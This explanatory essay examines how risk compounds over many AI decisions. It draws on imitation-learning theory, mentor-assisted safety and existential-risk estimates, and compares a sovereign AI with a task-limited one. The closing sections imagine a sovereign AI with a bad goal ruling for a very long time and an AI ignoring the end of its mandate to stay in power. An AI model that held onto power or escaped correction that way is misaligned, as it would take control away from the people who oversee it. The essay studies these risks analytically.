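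With DAgger, the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, in proportion to the length of the run. Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small. In the worst case, u is as large as the whole remaining run, and DAgger does no better than plain copying. Irrecoverable failures fall into this worst case, since no expert can bring the antibiotic back. DAgger therefore helps most with recoverable errors, which the health AI's risk calculation leaves out.

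A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), suggests that plain copying is less bad than this. It analyses machines trained with the log loss, which is also used to train language models and penalises a machine more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the machine's total shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the run, even without any feedback after the recordings. If the total at stake in the run is fixed, the shortfall doesn't depend on length at all. Consulting the expert during training can't improve on this in general, though it can in particular cases.

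The result requires that the machine can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same learned rule at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player did no worse on longer runs. A machine that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, which the researchers attributed to these needing a more complicated expert.

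A health AI is unlikely to represent exactly what people want. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting error, measured as the squared distance between the machine's behaviour and the expert's, can grow with the length of the run. If the best machine of the available kind has an error of 0.0001, training with the log loss can produce one whose error is that figure multiplied by the number of steps, or about 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Known methods that avoid this growth take an impractical amount of computing.

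Errors can compound faster when an AI chooses quantities that can take any value, such as budgets and doses. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run if both the expert and the AI trained to copy it act smoothly and predictably. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die away by themselves. In one test, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed every trained one. Committing to several actions at a time, or learning from more varied recordings of the expert, can prevent this growth. But where the system itself magnifies disturbances, recordings alone are not enough in the worst case, whatever the training method. A spreading epidemic is such a system, because a small difference in infections keeps doubling.

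These theorems do not give a value for p, because they count departures from an expert, and most departures would do the country no lasting harm. They also concern runs of the same length as the expert's recordings. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving an AI tasks that end, because people can demonstrate a whole vaccination campaign but not a century of health policy.

### Asking a mentor ever more rarely

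A machine can also get outside help before it makes a decision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a machine that can either act or ask a mentor what to do. Each decision's score is its chance of causing no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The machine tries to maximise the product of these scores, which is the same survival probability as in the health AI's calculation. The researchers wanted the machine to survive nearly as often as its mentor would, while asking for help on a smaller and smaller share of its decisions as the run got longer.

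A machine that asks its mentor for help ever more rarely can't, in general, be guaranteed to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one band doesn't help in the next. The wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. If the machine asks 1,000 times over a million decisions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 bands, and it gets about 450,000 decisions wrong. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is below one in 70,000, although its mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that any machine that asks ever more rarely can meet a problem like this, so in the worst case it must ask constantly or it will probably cause a catastrophe.

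The outlook improves if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that a machine can learn from a limited number of examples, and if an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The machine then follows its best guess about what the mentor would do in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the run gets longer, both the share of decisions on which it asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero, provided the designers set a stricter standard for what counts as familiar in longer runs.

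How quickly the machine's questions become less frequent depends on how many features it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the formula gives about 100,000 questions in a million decisions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the bound on the extra risk is also too weak to rule out anything, and describing a country's health surely takes more than ten. So the theorem shows that a machine can become self-sufficient in the long run, but it guarantees almost nothing about the health AI over a million decisions.

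The machine is compared with its mentor, so a machine with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the use.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. It gives the example of a machine with two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. The machine can't tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand. Most earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, or that the machine regularly returns to its starting state. Some of it scored the machine only on how well it did from wherever it had ended up. By that standard,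 a health AI that had ruined the last antibiotic could still get full marks if it then did as well as possible without one.

The assumption of regular returns to a starting state matters for task-limited AI, because restarting a video game restores the whole world, while ending a health task restores at most the AI. The mentor results don't need this assumption, because the machine in the follow-up runs without resets. Its safety depends entirely on having a person to ask, which an AI that nobody outside can correct does not have.

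### What a finished task leaves behind

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes tasks as things an AI can accomplish "once and for all", but the consequences of a task can continue after the work is over. If the AI recommends an antibiotic for animal feed and an official agrees, resistant bacteria go on spreading long after the AI is off. A task that looked successful can therefore lead to a failure years later, and a government that judged each task by its results on the last day would get the error rate wrong.

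A task may also leave something running. The AI might sensibly finish a job by writing a program that reorders vaccines automatically. If every task leaves behind a program that makes one high-stakes decision a day, then after 1,000 tasks the programs will make 1,000 such decisions a day, as many as the original health AI. The country would have gradually built a sovereign that nobody ordered. A government can prevent this by counting the decisions these programs make as well as the AI's own, and by giving the programs an end date too.

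Errors can pass from one task to the next through records, as when a wrong figure for hospital capacity in one task's notes becomes a premise of the next. If developers train a new version of the AI on the old version's plans, the error gets into the version that people would restore in a reset, so resetting no longer removes it. Many of the later mistakes would then have the same cause, so reviewers who have accepted the figure once may well accept it every time.

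Users can also choose the wrong tasks, and a perfectly obedient AI will carry out a bad order. If one order in 10,000 is ruinous and nobody notices, a thousand orders carry a 9.5% risk of ruin from users' mistakes. Adding the 9.5% risk that remains after good checking brings the total to about 18%. A sovereign with the right goal would not have this problem, though its makers may be unlikely to get the goal right.

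Arbital says the obvious disadvantage of a task-limited AI is the temptation to misuse it. Its owners face that temptation every time they use it, while people who build a sovereign face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks. The risks it lists include bad actors and "seductive and addictive applications", neither of which involves an AI that disobeys.

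### The argument over constant consultation

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano on Arbital centred on how much people should be involved between and during tasks. Yudkowsky favoured bounded tasks because he thought they require less knowledge of human values. His burrito-making genie only has to avoid unnecessary side effects and tell people about any large effects it expects, so that they can check. He thought even this would be hard, because a careless version of "minimise your impact" could lead to something extreme. But he also thought there was a more than 50% chance that a sovereign would be much harder to build.

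Christiano doubted that the supposedly easier instruction was easier. To know which side effects matter, an AI has to predict what its user would object to, and if it can do that, it can also predict most of the instructions the user would give. On that view, having to ask a real person is a large handicap for the genie, and it only avoids prediction errors. Christiano also thought those errors would mostly be harmless. An AI that slightly misjudges its user will do something the user doesn't quite want for a while, which is regrettable but different from pursuing an alien goal. An AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that a user would not order their own death.

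In reply, Yudkowsky (2015) raised the possibility that small prediction errors add up. If a person normally checks an AI's plans from ten angles, and misses a serious problem on any one check 60% of the time, all ten checks fail only 0.6% of the time, provided the misses are independent. An AI that replaces the person with its single most likely prediction would predict a miss on every check and let the problem through every time. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because a person's misses tend to be correlated. He worried more about a remark that a user would make in perhaps one round out of a hundred. Predicting that the user won't make it is reasonable for any one round, but leaving it out of every round could be catastrophic, and if the rounds never end, there might be a gradual decline over a million of them.

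An AI could avoid part of this trouble by drawing its predictions at random, so that the rare remark turned up about as often as it does in life, but this works only if it has the proportions right. In Yudkowsky's other example, a person can see into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. An AI that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations would not ask here either, because the tenth barrel looks like the others.

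Giving each of the health AI's decisions five minutes of human attention would occupy about 18 full-time reviewers, which a country could easily afford. But Christiano worried that the reviewers would need AI advisers to understand the decisions, and that somebody would have to review the advisers' decisions too. If each layer of advice multiplied the work by ten, three layers would take 18,000 reviewers. Drexler is more optimistic. He argues that asking people for advice will often be economical, and that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fastest part of the work.

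As a compromise between asking every time and hardly ever asking, suppose real reviewers check one task in ten and catch 90% of its errors, while the AI predicts their reviews of the other nine and catches 80%. Over a thousand tasks the risk is then about 17%, compared with 9.5% if people check everything and 63% if nobody does. This keeps most of the benefit with a tenth of the reviewing, provided the 80% figure is right. The government can check that figure by comparing what people caught in the reviewed tasks with what the AI predicted they would catch. If it gave up the last real reviews to save money, it would lose its way of noticing that the predictions had got worse.

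## Comparing the total risk with the risks of having no such AI

If the government never switches the health AI on, people will still run the country's health policy, and they can also make a mistake that nobody can undo. At any constant error rate above zero, a ministry that makes decisions for ever will eventually ruin an antibiotic too. The survival formula does not depend on who makes the decisions, so it also applies to ministries, treaties and whole civilisations. Compounding is an argument against a sovereign AI only if the AI's risk is larger than the risk it replaces.

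The best-known estimates of the risk of having no such AI are for humanity as a whole, so for comparison, suppose a sovereign AI protects the entire world. Like the health AI, it makes 1,000 high-stakes decisions a day, but an irrecoverable failure would be a catastrophe for everyone.

### One in six

Toby Ord, who later applied the half-life model to AI agents, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Such a catastrophe either kills everyone or otherwise permanently destroys humanity's potential. AI with the wrong goals accounted for most of the estimate, at one in ten. Ord put pandemics at one in 30, and climate change and nuclear war at one in 1,000 each.

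If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have a 50% chance of lasting about 380 years and a 16% chance of lasting 1,000. Ord doesn't expect people to survive long at that level. He argues that they need to reach existential security, where the risk is low and stays low because institutions keep new dangers under control. Even then, the remaining risk would compound. At 0.1% a century, the chance of lasting a million years is about one in 22,000.

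In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for pandemics and AI, some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. In a November 2025 interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", but said some bright people in the field still think it overblown.

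These figures are personal judgements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers have no data behind them and make guesses sound scientific. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is similarly sceptical. The objection also applies to Ord's one in six, so it is safest to treat that figure as an assumption, like the health AI's error rate, and vary it to see how the answer changes.

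### Thorstad's argument and the time of perils

A high constant risk also makes the future short. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each. The expected number of further centuries is then

(1 − r) / r

This gives 999 centuries if r is 0.1%, five if it is one in six, and four if it is 20%. In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts high or low. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is very high have less reason than they suppose to call reducing it astronomically important.

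The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) summarises the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has raised the danger and civilisation will either become stable or perish. Thorstad agrees that this would restore the case for reducing risk, but only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth less than half a century if the perils last 20 centuries.

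Thorstad doubts the arguments for expecting such a fall in risk. One, which Aschenbrenner made in 2020, is that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural existential risks, which Ord puts at only one in 10,000 for the century.

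Carl Shulman, a co-author of Forethought's paper on lock-in, is more hopeful. Pablo's *Duration of the time of perils* lists Shulman's seven reasons for thinking the risk will approach zero within a few centuries. They include cheap ways to detect and kill germs everywhere, local production that recovers quickly from disruption, and AI police that could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach such a state.

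Thorstad's critics do not need odds as good as Shulman's. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's argument works only if people are almost certain that the risk will never fall to nearly zero. A 10% chance of reaching a risk of 0.1% a century adds about 100 centuries to the expected future, far more than the five expected under a constant risk of one in six a century.

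Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect, as it did with the hidden flaw. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this leaves a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high, and a rate ten times lower gives a 61% chance. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should therefore put the chance at 31%. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's online version of the argument, compared humanity to a sports team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If the team wins most of them, it was probably better than the forecasters thought. Likewise, a civilisation that has lasted 79 centuries probably didn't face a high risk in each of them.

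A sovereign AI's risk compounds, but such an AI is also one of the main proposals for stopping humanity's risk from compounding. Two of Shulman's seven reasons rely on AI. Thorstad sets aside, for lack of space, the argument that a single AI-run authority might end the time of perils.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose first that the sovereign AI removes every other existential risk. It then has to beat a constant one in six a century. Surviving a century with a probability of 5/6 corresponds to a value of pn of 0.182 (minus the natural logarithm of 5/6), and the AI makes 36.5 million decisions in that time. The break-even error rate is

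0.182 / 36.5 million ≈ 5 in a billion

An AI would be safer than people only if its error rate were lower than this. A rate of one in a million is about 200 times too high. In six months, an AI with that rate would accumulate the same one-in-six risk that people face in a century.

By engineering standards, a target of 5 failures per billion decisions is not very demanding. It is one failure in about 5 million hours, which falls in level 2 of the four safety integrity levels. It is this lenient because the AI only has to match a risk of one in six per century, which is a terrible safety record. Showing that the AI meets the target is much harder. By the rule of three, it takes 600 million trial decisions without a failure, or about 1,600 years of testing at the AI's normal pace.

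The target also depends on what would happen without the AI. Ord's one-in-six risk includes one in ten from AI. If "no such AI" means that nobody builds a dangerous AI of any kind, the remaining risk is roughly 7% a century. If it means that one government holds back while others go ahead, most of the one-in-ten AI risk remains.

| Risk without the sovereign AI | Human survival over ten centuries | Break-even error rate over ten centuries | Break-even error rate over a hundred centuries |
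|---|---|---|---|
| One in six every century | 16% | 5 in a billion | 5 in a billion |
| About 7% every century (no dangerous AI) | 46% | 2 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| One in six for two centuries, then 0.1% | 69% | 1 in a billion | 1.3 in ten billion |

If the time of perils is real, the AI has to meet a stricter standard the longer it runs. Without the AI, people would have become safe after two centuries, but an AI with a constant error rate would keep adding the same risk every century.

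### Risks the AI does not remove

If the other risk stays at one in six per century, then to break even, an AI that removes only half of it has to be twice as reliable as one that removes all of it. With an error rate of 5 in a billion, it would leave humanity a 6.5% chance of lasting ten centuries, compared with 16% without it.

There are good reasons to expect some risk to remain. A report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sets out what would have to be true for AI to end the time of perils. The AI would have to cope with supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, and with wars between great powers, which may be harder still. It would also have to block every later misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely, keep out of the hands of bad actors and foresee dangers nobody has yet imagined. Bernard gives no probabilities for these five conditions, but if each had an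 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 33% of the time. They are probably correlated, since an AI that can meet one is more likely to meet the others, which would raise the figure. Bernard thinks it is reasonable to have low credence that AI would meet them all.

Some of the AI's risk comes all at once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which grow for as long as people remain exposed, from transition risks, which people face once in moving to a new situation. Hubinger's 10% is mostly a transition risk, so it would be wrong to repeat it for ten decades to get a 65% risk for the century. The chance that the AI's designers got its goal wrong is also a transition risk. If that chance is 5%, even an AI that never makes another error is riskier at first than having no such AI. If the risk without it is one in six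 per century, the cumulative risk takes 28 years to reach 5%.

If the AI's risk is one-off, timing also matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay gives people longer to work on alignment but also exposes them for longer to dangers that the AI might have removed. If those dangers carry a risk of one in six per century, waiting ten years adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk. The delay is worth it if ten years of research would cut the chance of a wrong goal from 5% to 3%, but not if it would cut it only to 4%.

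### Failures smaller and larger than extinction

The health AI's irrecoverable failure was the loss of an antibiotic in one country, so its error rate can't be compared directly with Ord's estimate, which covers only existential catastrophes. If only one in 1,000 of the world AI's irrecoverable failures were existential, an overall error rate of one in a million would mean an existential rate of one in a billion, and the existential risk would be well below the constant one in six. But the AI would also cause about 365 lesser, permanent disasters in ten centuries. Bernard reports that in one forecasting tournament both superforecasters and experts thought AI was ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe.

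The estimate of risk without such AI needs the same care. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that a nuclear war might kill most people without killing everyone, and that humanity could survive for a very long time even if civilisation collapsed.

Some failures could be worse than extinction. An AI that kept billions of people alive in misery would score perfectly on a measure that counts only survival. Adding up such outcomes requires a judgement of how bad they are, which the survival formula cannot provide, and an estimate of how long they would last.

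### How long a bad regime would last

The compounding argument applies to bad regimes as well as good ones. If a sovereign AI with a terrible goal controlled the world, and its rule had a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, that rule would last about a million years on average, with a half-life of about 693,000 years. At a one-in-a-trillion chance, the average would be a trillion years. With any constant chance above zero, the regime would eventually end, but it could last for ever if the chance fell fast enough for its sum over all years to be finite.

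The regime might end because of an event in space that the AI could not prevent, or because its copies stopped agreeing. The AI might also end a policy deliberately. For example, if it closed rural clinics only to reduce hospital deaths, it would reopen them if it found a better way to do that. Making the AI more intelligent should reduce the chance of accidents but could make deliberate policy changes more likely.

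This limit makes it possible to compare the risks. A 1% chance of a regime that lasts a million years on average amounts to 10,000 expected years of it, while a 10% chance of one that lasts a thousand years amounts to 100. If the first regime were endless, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any finite harm.

The prospect of release after a million years is not much comfort to anyone living under the regime, since that is more than a hundred times as long as people have had writing. The AI's error rate also can't be used as the yearly chance of release, because some errors, such as one that ruins an antibiotic, hurt the population and leave the AI in charge.

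### A mandate that ends

An AI with a fixed term makes a limited number of decisions, so its risk is limited too. Suppose the time of perils lasts two centuries with a risk of one in six per century, the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, and the AI's error rate is one in a billion. Over the first two centuries, the AI has a 7% chance of failure, compared with 31% for people on their own.

| Who is in charge | Survival over ten centuries | Survival over a hundred centuries |
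|---|---|---|
| People throughout | 69% | 63% |
| The AI throughout | 69% | 2.6% |
| The AI for two centuries, then people | 92% | 84% |

The AI is much safer than people during the perils but much more dangerous afterwards, when its risk is 3.6% a century against 0.1% for people. A mandate that covers only the perils provides the added safety without the AI's higher later risk. As with any operating period, the mandate has to be limited in number of decisions as well as in years.

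The gain depends on the other risks staying low after the AI leaves. Some of the protections Shulman describes, such as sterilisation equipment and local factories, would outlast the AI, but AI police would not. If the other risks returned to one in six per century at the handover, the chance of lasting ten centuries would be 22%, hardly better than the 16% without any AI. People would also need to have kept the skills to govern after two hundred years of rarely needing them.

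The plan also depends on the AI giving up power on the end date. If nobody else can correct the AI, nobody else can enforce that date either, and an AI with a bad goal would have the strongest reason to ignore it. A 5% chance that the AI stays in power lowers the chance of survival over a hundred centuries from 84% to 80%. That is still better than having either humans or the AI rule throughout. But the 5% is a guess about whether the AI would give up power, and its good behavior until then would be little evidence that it would.

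Renewing the AI's term is harder to judge than granting the original one. If the perils are over, each extra century under the AI is about 36 times as risky as handing over to people. If they are not, renewal is safer, because the risk per century is 3.6% under the AI and one in six under people. The decision therefore depends on whether the perils are over, and after two centuries most of the evidence about the state of the world would come from the AI.
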